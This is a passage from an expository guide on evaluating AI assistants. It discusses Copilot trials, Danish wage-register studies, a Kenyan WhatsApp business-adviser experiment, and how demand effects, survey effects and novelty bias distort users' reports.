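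Suppose someone uses Copilot to make a picture in 10 minutes that would have taken an hour by hand. An ordinary survey would record 50 minutes saved. If she would never have made the picture without Copilot, the department's rule would record 10 minutes lost. This correction is sensible, but it can go too far. The analyst spent 4 hours on charts worth £300, as much as 6 hours of her usual work, so she gained the equivalent of 2 hours. An ordinary survey would record 80 hours saved, and the department's rule would record 4 hours lost.

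With this correction, the Department for Business and Trade found small time savings on most kinds of task. Copilot saved the most time on writing tasks, but scheduling meetings and generating images took longer with it. Of the 300 people whose diaries the evaluators analysed, 72% were satisfied with Copilot and fewer than 1% were dissatisfied. But the evaluators found no evidence that the time savings had made the department more productive, and colleagues without licences had not noticed any improvement.

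The interviews with colleagues who had no licences are weak evidence against Copilot, because only six people took part and a few minutes saved by someone else are easy to miss. The evaluators also watched 11 people do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without, and an analyst scored the results without knowing who had used it. This avoids relying on users' estimates, but 11 people are far too few to measure a small effect. The evaluation found high satisfaction and no evidence of greater output, but it doesn't show that output stayed the same.

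The Department for Work and Pensions surveyed 1,716 Copilot users and a comparison group of 2,535 colleagues without licences, and adjusted for differences in their jobs, grades and enthusiasm for AI. It estimated that Copilot saved 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. Users also rated their job satisfaction 0.56 points higher than non-users did, on a seven-point scale.

The two evaluations covered different people, so the fall from 26 minutes to 19 does not measure how much users exaggerate. The comparison group does not solve every problem either, because staff got licences by volunteering or being nominated by colleagues. Users may therefore have been quicker or more contented to begin with, and nobody surveyed them before the trial. All the outcomes were still self-reported. Even if the 19 minutes are exactly right, they measure speed, and the department's gain depends on how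 people used the time. Many users said they had moved on to more valuable work, such as planning and running projects.

### Pay and hours in Danish registers

Danish employers report every worker's pay and hours each month, so researchers can compare what people say about AI with records kept for other reasons. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked each person's answers to these records. The workers came from 11 occupations in which chatbots should be especially useful, including software development, marketing, teaching and law.

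Chatbot users earn more than similar non-users, but chatbots did not raise their pay. Users whose employers encouraged chatbot use earned about 9% more than similar people who neither used chatbots nor were encouraged to, and other users earned about 4% more. These gaps were just as large before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, because the people who later took up chatbots were already better paid.

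Humlum and Vestergaard therefore took the change in users' earnings since November 2022 and subtracted the change in non-users' earnings over the same period, a method called *difference-in-differences*. If non-users' pay rose by 6% and users' pay by 7%, for example, the estimated effect would be 1 percentage point. The method assumes that, without chatbots, both groups' pay would have changed by the same amount. The researchers compared the groups' pay trends in earlier years and adjusted for differences.

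"Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects" found no effect on chatbot users' earnings or recorded hours two years after ChatGPT's launch, and its confidence intervals rule out average effects larger than 2%. It also found no effect among people who used chatbots every day, or among those who said they saved more than an hour a day.

The average result doesn't contradict what users said. In an earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) put the average time saving at 3%, or about 14 minutes of an eight-hour day. If employers passed on half of that in wages, pay would rise by 1.5%, which the data cannot rule out. Reports of saving more than an hour a day are harder to reconcile with the pay data, because an hour is an eighth of the working day and one might expect at least a few employers to have noticed and rewarded the people who saved that much.

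When asked whether AI chatbots had affected their earnings, 97.7% of users said no, which agreed with the registers. People gave poor answers to effect questions about training courses and time saved, but the counterfactual is easier to imagine for pay. Most people know what their salary is and why it last went up, but few know how long a report would have taken without help.

People who used chatbots were more likely to have changed occupation since 2022, and those who did saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than other employed Danes, but they were too few to affect the average. It is unclear how much chatbots contributed to these changes, because people often change occupation for better pay, and people new to an occupation may find chatbots especially useful.

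### Where the saved time could have gone

Users' reports could be accurate even if the Danish results are correct. Workers may have saved an hour a day and used the time to rest or do better work, or their employers may have kept the gain as profit, and none of this would appear in wage records.

Extra rest seems to explain little. In the Danish survey, 85% of users said they had put saved time into other tasks, and fewer than 10% mentioned extra breaks or leisure. Some people may not have wanted to admit to longer breaks, so the true share could be higher. Recorded hours would not show this, because someone who finishes early and reads the news until five o'clock is still recorded as working a full day.

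Some of the time went into work that AI had created. Around 17% of users at workplaces that promoted chatbots said they had taken on entirely new tasks because of the chatbots, compared with 8% elsewhere. About a third of these new AI-related tasks involved checking what AI had produced or making sure it followed the rules. Even among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% reported extra work because of AI, mostly from monitoring and responding to their students' use of it. A survey of only AI users can measure the time a student saves on an essay, but it misses the extra work for a teacher who doesn't use AI.

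In the Department for Work and Pensions trial, 73% of users said that Copilot had improved the quality of their work. They may be right, but this is another user-reported benefit. An evaluator could test it by having someone grade the work without knowing who had used AI.

Employers' profit is the most serious possibility, but the Danish study could not examine it directly because the researchers had firms' accounts only up to 2022. They found that workplaces that encouraged chatbots employed as many people as before and spent as much on wages. Such a workplace can be more profitable only if the same staff produce more or their output sells for more. Humlum and Vestergaard cite a 2026 survey of firms in which managers saw little effect of AI on revenue per worker. But managers, too, can misjudge what would have happened without AI, and a company may need years to reorganise its work around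 a new tool.

The researchers also suggest that workers may overestimate how much time they save, as METR's programmers did, or that they may enjoy having a chatbot and accept unchanged pay in return for easier or more interesting work. In METR's survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence because nobody had to pay and an AI model had estimated the salaries.

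Flat wages therefore don't prove the reports false. But the defender has only listed places where a gain might be, and each needs its own evidence. A ministry that buys Copilot to make its staff happier can cite the higher job satisfaction, though the staff who volunteered may differ from the rest. If the aim is to process more applications, the ministry should count how many are processed.

### A business adviser on WhatsApp

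If an assistant improves a small-business owner's decisions, any extra profit goes to her, so her income is a fairer test of the assistant than an employee's salary. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) describes such a test with 640 business owners in Kenya. The paper has since been published in *Management Science*, with "AI" in the title spelled out as "Artificial Intelligence".

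The owners ran food stalls, poultry farms, clothes shops and internet cafés. Half were 26 or younger, and about half had finished college. The researchers recruited them in 2023 through a Facebook advertisement that did not mention AI, and surveyed them three times before the trial began. They then randomly selected 322 owners to get access to a GPT-4-based adviser on WhatsApp. When an owner asked a question, the adviser offered three to five suggestions suited to a Kenyan business with little money, and the owner could type a number to get more detail on one of them.

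The other 318 owners received links to business guides from the International Labour Organization. Earlier studies had found that people rarely read such guides and that sending them has no effect on a business. The guides therefore served as a kind of placebo, so that both groups were offered help. Only one owner in the trial mentioned a guide when describing changes to the business.

In four surveys after the start, owners reported their revenue and profit for the past 7 days and the past 30 days. All four figures are noisy, because one good market day can double a week's sales. The researchers therefore combined them into a *performance index*. From each figure, they subtracted the control group's average, then divided by the control group's standard deviation. Monthly profit in the control group averaged 25,699 shillings with a standard deviation of 27,924, so an owner who earned 53,623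 shillings scored 1 on that part. They also capped extreme values so that a few very large businesses could not dominate the result.

The adviser had no detectable effect on average. The 2024 version put the effect at 0.05 SD, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.16. But the researchers had registered a plan to compare owners who had been doing well before the trial with those who had been doing badly, and these two halves of the sample moved in opposite directions:

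| | Effect on the index | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker half before the trial | −0.09 SD | −0.15 to −0.03 |
| Stronger half before the trial | +0.19 SD | −0.02 to +0.38 |

In the published article, the weaker businesses did nearly 10% worse and the stronger ones did perhaps more than 15% better. After a correction for testing several effects, the evidence is firmer for the loss (p = 0.02) than for the gain (p = 0.09).

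### The same advice in different hands

Most earlier experiments with AI at work had found that it helped the weakest workers most. To explain the opposite result, Otis and colleagues searched the WhatsApp messages and the owners' descriptions of what they had changed. Weak and strong owners asked about as many questions, on similar topics, and received similar advice. A statistical model did no better than chance at telling the two groups apart by their questions. Both groups also acted on the advice, since words from the adviser's answers tended to appear later in their accounts of changes to the business.

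Weaker and stronger owners differed in which advice they took. In the weaker half, 41% of owners without the adviser described discounts, free offers or advertising. According to the trial's online appendix, access to the adviser raised that share by 12 percentage points, but it did not raise the share among strong owners. A discount costs money immediately and pays off only if it brings in enough new customers. Strong owners with the adviser described more specific changes, such as finding another source of power during blackouts or renting out gaming accessories in an internet café.

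This explanation fits the data, but the trial did not test it directly. The researchers did not assign owners to follow particular suggestions, and searching for words like "discount" is a crude way to classify business decisions. In a February 2024 version, Otis and colleagues thought that weak owners had done worse because they asked for help with harder problems, but they later dropped that explanation. The researchers planned the comparison of weak and strong owners, but looked for the reasons only afterwards, by exploring the data.

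If the difficulty was choosing among suggestions, a model stronger than GPT-4 might do less harm by making fewer poor ones. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that users need some expertise of their own to benefit from AI, and that there is some evidence human coaches can help supply it.

Owners in this trial reported their own profits, and no one checked the figures against account books. Like farmers' remembered harvests, these profits count as measured outcomes, but they could mislead if the adviser changed how owners kept their books. An owner who starts recording every expense may find she earns less than she thought. The researchers asked about 16 management practices, including record-keeping, and found no clear overall change.

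### How an average hides the owners who lose

The appendix to *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, contains no survey question asking owners to rate the AI adviser. Owners did rate the quality and relevance of the advice they received from all sources combined, and access to the adviser had no consistent effect on these ratings. The trial therefore can't show whether the owners who lost money would have praised the adviser.

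When owners described changes to their businesses, some mentioned the adviser without being asked. Access to it raised the share who did so by 10 percentage points among strong owners but by only 2 among weak owners, an increase that could be due to chance. Praise therefore came mostly from the group that seems to have gained, which hints that users can judge whether they benefited. But an evaluator who collected these comments as testimonials would have heard little from the group that lost.

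Weak owners had a good reason not to notice a loss. Between the surveys before the trial and those after it began, average monthly profit in the control group rose from about 20,100 to 25,700 shillings. When businesses are growing, an owner whom bad advice holds back can still see her profit rise. An invented example, with monthly profits in shillings, shows what a deployer would then learn from ratings:

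| | Profit last year | Profit now without the adviser | Profit now with the adviser | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker half | 8,000 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 4.0 |
| Stronger half | 24,000 | 30,000 | 34,500 | 4.6 |
| Average | 16,000 | 20,000 | 21,750 | 4.3 |

A low-performing business owner has seen her profit rise by 1,000 shillings since she got the AI adviser, so she rates it 4 out of 5. But her monthly profit would be 1,000 shillings higher without it. This loss isn't visible in the average rating of 4.3, and breaking the ratings down by group doesn't help much, because a group average of 4.0 still looks satisfactory.

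Measuring average profit is not enough either. Half of the owners are worse off with the adviser, but average profit is still 8.75% higher because the strong businesses are larger and count for more in the average. To detect the losses, an evaluator has to compare weak owners who have the adviser with weak owners who don't.

A researcher who compares enough subgroups will eventually find one that appears to lose purely by chance. Otis and colleagues limited this risk by naming three characteristics in advance: earlier business performance, gender and previous use of ChatGPT. Only earlier performance made a clear difference. Estimates from half the sample are also less precise than estimates from the whole, so testing whether an assistant harms its weakest users requires a larger trial than measuring its average effect.

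## Answers shaped by what the researcher seems to want

The weak business owner in the last example was sincere but mistaken when she rated her AI adviser 4 out of 5 because her profit had risen. Users may also say what they think the person asking wants to hear. If a charity gives a farmer a free chatbot and someone then phones to ask whether it helped, she can easily guess which answer would please the caller.

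The psychologist Martin Orne drew attention to this problem around 1960. He used the term *demand characteristics* for all the cues from which participants can infer what the researcher is looking for, such as rumours, instructions, the experimenter's manner and the procedure. A demand effect is the resulting change in what participants say or do. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019) note in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* that the economist Zizzo traced such effects both to social pressure from the experimenter and to participants' guesses about how they ought to behave.

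Several other effects look similar in survey data:

| | What influences the farmer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Demand effect | Her guess about what the study hopes to find | She credits the chatbot with her harvest because the study seems to be about harvests |
| Courtesy | Good manners | She praises the chatbot as she would praise any gift |
| Social desirability | Her wish to look good | She says that she tests her soil every year |
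| Hawthorne effect | Her knowledge that someone is watching | She weeds more carefully before a visit |
| Placebo effect | Her expectation that the help will work | Any confident advice makes her worry less about pests |

Researchers define these terms differently, and some use "Hawthorne effect" and "demand effect" interchangeably. In a satisfaction survey, courtesy bias and demand effects are hard to separate because the polite answer is usually the one the researcher hopes for.

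It matters whether a farmer who wants to please researchers changes her answer or her behaviour. Suppose she knows they hope a chatbot will get people to weed more often. She may weed once and say she did it twice, or she may really weed twice and harvest more maize. Weighing the maize avoids the false report, but the result still includes the real extra maize from the second weeding. That result is a poor guide to what the chatbot will do for farmers who have no researcher to please.

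### Two copies of the same video

In a field experiment in Bangalore, Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012) measured how much people's opinions of a product depend on who seems to have made it. *"Yours is Better!" Participant Response Bias in HCI* (HCI is human–computer interaction) reports their interviews with 250 auto rickshaw drivers and 200 students at an elite science institute, all men. Each man watched a 21-second music video on two identical smartphones and said which looked better, or whether they looked the same.

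In the first experiment, with 200 of the men, the two clips were also identical, but the interviewer said that she was trying to improve video players and that one of the phones used her new player. She asked for an honest opinion. The clip on her player was preferred by 103 men and the other by 41, while 56 saw no difference. Those with a preference were about 2.5 times as likely to choose hers. If these 144 men had split evenly, 72 would have chosen each clip, so her remark seems to have changed the answers of about 31 men, or 15% of the sample.

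When a foreign interviewer spoke to drivers through a translator, 35 men chose her clip and 7 chose the other. This 5 to 1 ratio was the highest of any group. With the local interviewer, or with students, the ratio was between 1.7 to 1 and 2.3 to 1.

The second experiment had a right answer. Dell and colleagues made one clip visibly worse by cutting its resolution and halving its frame rate. Some men heard nothing about who had made either player, while the interviewer told others that the worse clip was playing on hers. Each row covers 50 men:

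| | Preferred the worse clip | Preferred the better clip | Saw no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers, no player described as the interviewer's | 4 | 38 | 8 |
| Drivers, local interviewer's player | 18 | 29 | 3 |
| Drivers, foreign interviewer's player | 27 | 19 | 4 |
| Students, no player described as the interviewer's | 1 | 47 | 2 |
| Students, foreign interviewer's player | 10 | 38 | 2 |

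The foreign interviewer would have concluded that drivers slightly preferred the worse clip, by 27 to 19. That margin could be due to chance (p = 0.24), but the rise from 4 to 27 in the number of drivers choosing the worse clip could not. Even among the students, who were in graduate school like the interviewers, the number rose from 1 to 10.

The evidence that the foreign interviewer had more influence than the local one is weaker. The difference was not significant with identical clips and only just significant with the degraded one (p = 0.049). With the foreign interviewer, the drivers also faced two people instead of one, because the local interviewer translated. Each role was filled by only one woman, so something personal to either of them could explain the difference.

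Many participants seem to have believed what they said. One student explained that the interviewer's player had a better frame rate and less blur, although the clips were identical. A driver, however, asked the interviewer not to be cross if his answer "wasn't the right one", which suggests he thought there was a right answer. A deployer therefore can't solve the problem by asking users to be honest or by trusting the ones who give detailed reasons.

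Other users' opinions, as well as the interviewer's, may shape a respondent's answers. In *You Can Always Do Better!*, Vashistha, Okeke and colleagues (2018) studied how *social proof*, the influence of what other people appear to think, affects this kind of bias. A survey that opens by mentioning thousands of happy users gives respondents a cue about what others think.

### Pushing harder to see how far answers move

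Researchers can't observe how much their participants want to please them, but they can ask for a particular answer and see how far the results shift. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth turned this idea into a method for putting limits on demand effects:

1. Randomly divide participants into two groups.
2. Tell one group that the researchers expect or want a high answer, and the other that they expect or want a low one.
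3. Take the two group averages as the ends of a range. The average that people would have given with no wish to please should lie between them.

The method assumes that people generally do not defy the request. In a test where participants did the same task before and after a strong request, about 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% did not move and 5% moved the other way.

It also assumes that the request outweighs any cues already in the study. Suppose users' gratitude raises ratings by 1 point, and a request for low ratings lowers them by only half a point. Even the low end of the range is then half a point above the true average.

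De Quidt and colleagues tried the method on 11 standard tasks, such as sharing money, investing it and pressing keys for pay, with about 19,000 people online. As a weak signal, the researchers told some participants that they expected people who saw the instructions to do more than they normally would, and told others that they expected people to do less. The two groups' averages differed by only 0.13 SD across the tasks. As a strong signal, the researchers told participants that they would "do us a favor" by doing more, or less. This produced an average gap of 0.6 SD, ranging from 0.23 to 1.06 between tasks.

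None of these tasks involved rating a product, so applying the figures to a chatbot is speculative. But suppose that users rate a chatbot's helpfulness at 7.8 out of 10 on average, with an SD of 2, and that another group rates a printed guide at 6.9. A gap of 0.13 SD is 0.26 points, and a gap of 0.6 SD is 1.2 points. If each range is centred on the ordinary rating, the evaluator gets:

| | Ordinary rating | Range with weak signals | Range with strong signals |
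|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 7.8 | 7.67 to 7.93 | 7.2 to 8.4 |
| Printed guide | 6.9 | 6.77 to 7.03 | 6.3 to 7.5 |
| Chatbot minus guide | 0.9 | 0.64 to 1.16 | −0.3 to 2.1 |

The lower limits in the last row are the chatbot's lowest rating minus the guide's highest, which is the worst case for the chatbot. The chatbot still leads when the signals are weak, but a wish to please could explain its whole lead when they are strong.

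An evaluator therefore has to judge which signal is at least as strong as the pressure her users already feel. De Quidt and colleagues think the weak signal is enough for most experiments. With either signal, the range covers only demand effects. Users who misjudge how they would have managed without the chatbot will do so in both groups, so the error will remain in both averages.

### Strangers online and farmers on the phone

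Studies of online surveys mostly find little sign of demand effects. *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2018) repeated five political science experiments with over 12,000 respondents. One tested whether people choosing between news articles favoured outlets friendly to their own party. Some respondents learned the hypothesis beforehand, but their answers supported it no more than the other respondents' answers did.

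Mummolo and Peterson offered some people an extra 25 cents for answers that supported the hypothesis. This increased one effect by 14 percentage points among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The bonus made no detectable difference in samples from a commercial survey company. Many respondents could not pick the hypothesis from a list even after reading it, so inattention may have protected the results from bias.

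Later work supports this. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* reports that learning the hypothesis changed what participants thought the study was about, but not their behaviour, judgements or attitudes. *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference* tested whether a dishonest researcher could use strong signals to reverse well-known results. This failed both in the laboratory and online, but strong signals could create an effect where none existed in large online samples. The review *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026) concludes that the likely impact is limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with it.

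These findings are reassuring about anonymous ratings inside an app, but much less so about interviews on behalf of an organisation that provides a free service. Mummolo and Peterson describe automated online studies as the setting where demand effects are least likely. In laboratories, these effects come mainly from subtle cues given by a researcher in the room, and no researcher is present when people fill in an online form.

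Most of these studies also test whether demand changes the *difference* between two groups, where errors common to both cancel. A survey of users has no second group, so these errors remain. Its purpose is also far easier to guess. A farmer who hears "Did the chatbot help you?" knows what the call is about, while a respondent in a political experiment sees only one version of a story and has to imagine the other.

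A user who wants to keep a free service has a reason to praise it even if she doesn't care what the researcher thinks. Paid online participants have no such stake in the product they are judging.

The Bangalore drivers' situation is closer to the farmer's. When the foreign interviewer linked herself to the worse clip, the share of drivers who chose it rose from 8% to 54%, or more than one standard deviation. That change was larger than the average gap the strong online signals produced, although the interviewer only mentioned that the video player was hers. This was one small experiment about video quality, and a farmer may hold firmer views about her own harvest than about a clip she has seen once. Even so, an evaluator who plans to send interviewers to users' homes should not assume that the small online effects apply.

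### Seed that farmers could not identify

Medical researchers often control for expectations with a *double-blind* trial, in which neither the patients nor the staff treating them know who has received the real drug. Bulte, Beekman and colleagues (2014), in *Behavioral Responses and the Impact of New Agricultural Technologies*, did the same with cowpea seed in Tanzania. They randomly assigned 583 households to four groups. In an open trial, farmers learned whether their seed was improved or traditional. In a blind trial, they learned only that it could be either, and the staff who handed it out did not know which it was. The improved seed was already coated with a purple protective powder, so the researchers dusted the traditional seed with the same powder to make the two look alike. Staff later weighed the harvests.

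| | Improved seed | Traditional seed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers knew which they had | 9.9 kg | 7.2 kg | 2.6 kg |
| Farmers did not know | 9.9 kg | 9.4 kg | 0.5 kg |

In the open trial, the improved seed appeared to raise harvests by about 36%, but in the blind trial it made no clear difference. Traditional seed did badly only when farmers knew they were planting it.

This result could arise without anyone giving a false answer. Farmers who knew they had improved seed were more likely to plant it in good soil, and those who knew they had traditional seed used smaller plots. Recorded differences in land, labour and other inputs explained little of the gap, so Bulte and colleagues think farmers also adjusted their effort in ways the survey missed. They were probably farming sensibly more than trying to please the researchers, since people save their best land for the seed they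 expect to do best. But the result shows that participants' beliefs can affect a trial even when the harvest is weighed.

The trial has serious weaknesses. The researchers had no harvest measurement for 44% of households, mostly because the farmers had not planted the seed. The blind comparison is also imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, runs from about −2.4 to 3.4 kg, which includes the 2.6 kg found in the open trial.

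Berk Özler criticised an early version of the study in the World Bank's *Mind Your Cowpeas and Cues*. Local shops sold improved seed with the purple powder on it, so farmers in the blind trial may have guessed that they had improved seed. When he also counted farmers who harvested nothing as zero, the gap between the two groups with traditional seed disappeared. Bulte and colleagues made a similar calculation for the published version and found a gap of 17%, which could have been due to chance. The improved seed still did significantly better than traditional seed in the open trial but not in the blind one.

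Özler's other objection is that no government would hand out seed without telling farmers what it was. An open trial therefore measures what a policymaker needs to know, including any extra effort farmers make because of the seed. The same argument applies to an AI assistant. If a farmer works harder because she trusts the chatbot's plan, that is part of the chatbot's effect. But the good soil and hours of weeding she gives to one crop are unavailable to her other crops, so an evaluator who measures only the crop the chatbot advises on will overstate the gain. Measuring the whole farm's income avoids this, though with more noise.

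### When the survey itself changes behaviour

Interviews can also affect people who have no wish to please anyone. *Being surveyed can change later behavior and related parameter estimates* (Zwane, Zinman and colleagues, 2011) reports five field studies in which researchers randomly chose whom to survey about health or household finances, then measured the use of a related product without relying on participants' own reports. In the three health studies, people who had been surveyed were more likely to treat their drinking water or take out medical insurance. In the two studies of small loans, the survey had no detectable effect on borrowing. Zwane and colleagues suggest that a survey can draw attention to things people would otherwise overlook.

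Interviewing both groups equally often does not always solve this problem. Suppose a chatbot works mainly by reminding farmers to apply fertiliser, and researchers phone everyone each month to ask whether they have done so. The calls remind the control farmers too, so the chatbot will look useless even if it would help farmers who get no calls. In one of the health studies, frequent questions about diarrhoea distorted the estimated benefit of cleaner water sources.

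A researcher can check for this by randomly choosing some people in each group to interview rarely or never, then comparing everyone's results using records that need no interview. The rice trial in Odisha had a similar structure, with surveys of some farmers and satellite estimates for all.

### Independent interviewers and hidden sponsors

The simplest remedy is to send interviewers who have no connection with the product, as Dell and colleagues recommend. Their results support this: when the interviewer did not claim either player as their own, 38 of 50 drivers chose the better clip and only 4 chose the worse one. But users respond to the connection they perceive. A farmer who hears the chatbot's name in the first sentence may assume that she is talking to its maker, even if an outside firm employs the interviewer.

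Local interviewers may help, but 18 of 50 drivers still told the local woman that they preferred her clip, even though it was worse. People can also be less truthful with outsiders because they distrust their motives. Dell and colleagues cite a study in Kenya where respondents admitted lying to interviewers from outside the community for this reason.

An evaluator can also hide who is paying for the survey or which product it concerns. For example, she might ask farmers to rate all their sources of advice, listing the chatbot between the radio and their neighbours. This makes the preferred answer harder to guess, but Orne's work suggests that participants who lack obvious cues will look for subtler ones. The evaluator then no longer knows what they have guessed. She still has to obtain informed consent, and lying about the sponsor could make people distrust later surveys.

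A factual question such as "How many bags did you harvest?" leaves users less room to please the researcher than "Did the chatbot help?", though they can still exaggerate. Exam scores, payroll records and satellite images don't rely on the user's answer, so they protect best against false reports. But they still reflect anything participants do differently because of what they believe, as the Tanzanian harvests did.

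### When a printed guide is not an equal rival

Changed behaviour calls for a comparison group that feels the same pressure. This is a major reason for using an active control instead of a group that gets nothing. De Quidt and colleagues' model shows what it has to achieve. If D is the amount that demand adds to the average result in each group, then

measured difference = true difference + (D with the chatbot − D with the other help)

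The active control only has to make demand effects equal in the two groups, not eliminate them. Random assignment can't ensure this, because the pressure to give the answer the researcher seems to want comes from the help people receive after they are assigned.

A chatbot and a printed guide are unlikely to put equal pressure on people to give high ratings. The chatbot is new, addresses people by name and seems expensive, while the guide looks like something the researchers already had. Most people given the chatbot will guess that the study is about it. In the invented ratings above, the chatbot led the guide by 0.9 points. If this pressure added 0.8 points to the chatbot's rating and 0.2 to the guide's, the true lead was only 0.3.

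The guide group may also be disappointed. If its members know that others got a chatbot, they may put in less effort, as the Tanzanian farmers seem to have done with ordinary seed. Demand then raises the chatbot group's results while disappointment lowers the guide group's, which widens the gap in measured harvests as well as in ratings. Business guides like those in the Kenyan trial of an AI adviser do give the control group something, but people rarely read them and are unlikely to expect as much from them as from a chatbot.

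Evaluators can check for unequal pressure by asking both groups, soon after they receive the help, how much they expect to gain from it and what they think the study is testing. If the answers differ greatly, the active control has probably failed to equalise the pressure. Similar answers are encouraging, but people with the same beliefs may still differ in how much they want to please the researcher.

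Another approach, which De Quidt and colleagues suggest, is to tell both groups that the researchers hope for a high result. If the message is strong enough to outweigh other cues, both groups will have similar beliefs about what the researchers want. In their key-pressing task, which measured how much pay increased effort, estimates made this way were within 10% of the ordinary estimate. With ratings out of 10, however, users who would already have given the chatbot a 9 can't raise their rating much, so the message may raise the guide's rating more than the chatbot's.

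It is usually better to compare a chatbot with something more like it. The British trial of personal advice gave both groups the same model and the same kind of conversation, and 59.5% of the people who had only discussed a hobby said they had followed the chatbot's advice. A farm trial could similarly compare two chatbots that look alike, one with local soil and weather data and one with only general advice. Farmers would have little reason to favour either, and staff need not know who has which. But such a trial measures only what the local data add. A ministry choosing between a chatbot and a cheap leaflet still has to compare those two, and should rely on results that don't depend on what farmers report.

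## Reactions to a tool because it is new

Users who have had a tool for only a week can give flattering answers because it is new, even if the evaluator hides every hint of what she hopes to hear. This novelty effect, which fades as people get used to a tool, can change how much they like it, how much they use it and how well they perform with it, but not always in the same direction. A clerk may enjoy a new assistant and open it twenty times a day out of curiosity without finishing any more work. Two months later he may open it only three times a day, for the jobs it does well, and get more done.

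Users who believe that a program contains AI may also expect a lot from it and rate it more highly as a result. This effect can last as long as the belief does, even after years of use. Tests of users' work in the first week, however, make the tool look less useful than it will become, because beginners write poor requests and trust wrong answers. A short trial can therefore both overstate satisfaction and understate performance.

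### The same chatbot under two labels

In *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*, Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026) tested how much the word "new" by itself affects people's evaluations. They gave 48 people pairs of mice, keyboards, search engines and AI chatbots. The two versions in each pair worked identically and differed only in superficial features, such as colour and font, and in whether they were labelled "old" or "new". The researchers varied which version got which label and which came first, so neither colour nor order could explain the results.

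Up to 77% of participants (37 of 48) preferred the version labelled "new", depending on the device. If the label had no effect, about 24 would have been expected to prefer it. Participants also rated the "new" search engine up to 7.1% higher. Performance changed less, and only in accuracy. People missed the target 9.7% less often with the "new" mouse and made up to 7.2% fewer errors on the "new" keyboard. People who scored high on a test of enthusiasm for technology were still biased in their judgements.

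People rated the chatbot they preferred up to 11.6% higher than the other one. This figure does not measure how much the "new" label raised ratings, because some people preferred the "old" chatbot. If 60% of users preferred the "new" chatbot and rated it 10% higher, while 40% preferred the "old" one and rated that 10% higher, the "new" chatbot's average lead would be only 6 − 4 = 2%.

The experiment isolates the effect of *believing* that something is new. Participants had only just encountered both versions, so the experiment can't show how fast the preference fades. Some may also have guessed that the "new" version was the researchers' own and favoured it for that reason, as the Bangalore drivers did with the interviewer's video player.

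People used to an older version may react in the opposite way. Glebko, Kharitonova and colleagues (2025) studied users who favour an old interface over its update in *The baby duck syndrome as cognitive bias in user-interface interaction*. According to HSE, the Russian university where they work, one experiment compared the old and new versions of the Airbnb app. Early ratings may therefore be unfairly low when a firm replaces a familiar assistant and unfairly high when it introduces its first one.

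### A mouse that supposedly contained AI

*AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026) reports an experiment on expectation in which 28 students clicked on targets of various sizes and distances. They used the same ordinary office mouse throughout, but the researchers described it in three ways. The first description was of a plain mouse. In the second, the mouse supposedly used AI to predict and smooth the cursor's path, and the researchers staged a small connection error to make this convincing. In the third, students rested their left hand on a fake sensor that supposedly adjusted the mouse to their heart rate and sweat.

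| | Plain mouse | "Predictive AI" | "AI with body sensor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected performance (1 to 7) | 3.61 | 5.57 | 5.64 |
| Workload afterwards (0 to 100) | 39.2 | 37.6 | 35.7 |
| Usability afterwards (0 to 100) | 83.2 | 82.7 | 73.3 |
| Clicks that missed | 9.0% | 8.2% | 9.0% |

The claim that the mouse used AI raised students' expectations by about two points out of seven. After using it, however, they found the work no easier and the mouse no more usable, and they were no faster or more accurate. The low usability score for the sensor version may be due to chance, since two statistical tests disagreed about it.

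The results seem to conflict with those of Ma and colleagues, who found that a label changed opinions after use as well. This may be partly because the questions differed. People who must choose between two identical things need some reason, and "new" is the only one available, whereas people rating how tiring a task was can answer from experience. In interviews, the students did describe the "predictive" mouse as "smoother" and "faster", although their questionnaire scores had barely changed. Mouse users also see immediately whether a click has hit, while the quality of a search result leaves more room for opinion.

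Misses fell by 9% in relative terms with the "predictive" mouse, about as much as with Ma and colleagues' "new" mouse, but the "predictive" mouse study had only 28 participants, too few to distinguish such a change from chance. Evidence on AI placebos is mixed. Von Felten and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who believed they had AI support performed no better but still rated their performance higher after the task.

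### How a two-week average differs from a six-month one

Neither experiment followed people for long enough to see a reaction fade. If the extra liking halves at regular intervals, a simple formula describes it:

rating after t weeks = L + N × 0.5^(t/h)

L is the level at which ratings settle, N is the extra liking on the first day, and h is the number of weeks in which the extra halves. The average over the first T weeks is

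L + N × (1 − 0.5^(T/h)) × h ÷ (0.693 × T)

Take an invented assistant that users will eventually rate 3.5 out of 5, with one extra point on the first day that halves every four weeks:

| | Rating |
|---|---|
| First day | 4.50 |
| Average of the first two weeks | 4.35 |
| Average of the first six months | 3.72 |
| Average of the last four weeks of those six months | 3.52 |

Suppose the firm has an older tool with a steady rating of 3.9. In a two-week pilot, the new assistant averages 0.45 points higher, but its rating drops below the old tool's after just over five weeks. Even its six-month average is 0.22 points too high, because it includes the enthusiastic early ratings. Ratings from the final month are a better guide than either average.

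An evaluator who can't wait for ratings to settle could try to forecast the settled rating from three readings. For example, ratings of 4.5, 4.0 and 3.75 at weeks 0, 4 and 8 fall by 0.5 and then by half as much. If each later fall is also half the one before, the rating will settle at 3.5. But a small error in a reading can change the forecast considerably. If chance had made the last reading 3.85, the second fall would be 0.3 times the first, and extending that ratio would give a forecast of 3.79.

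### Ratings that rise with use

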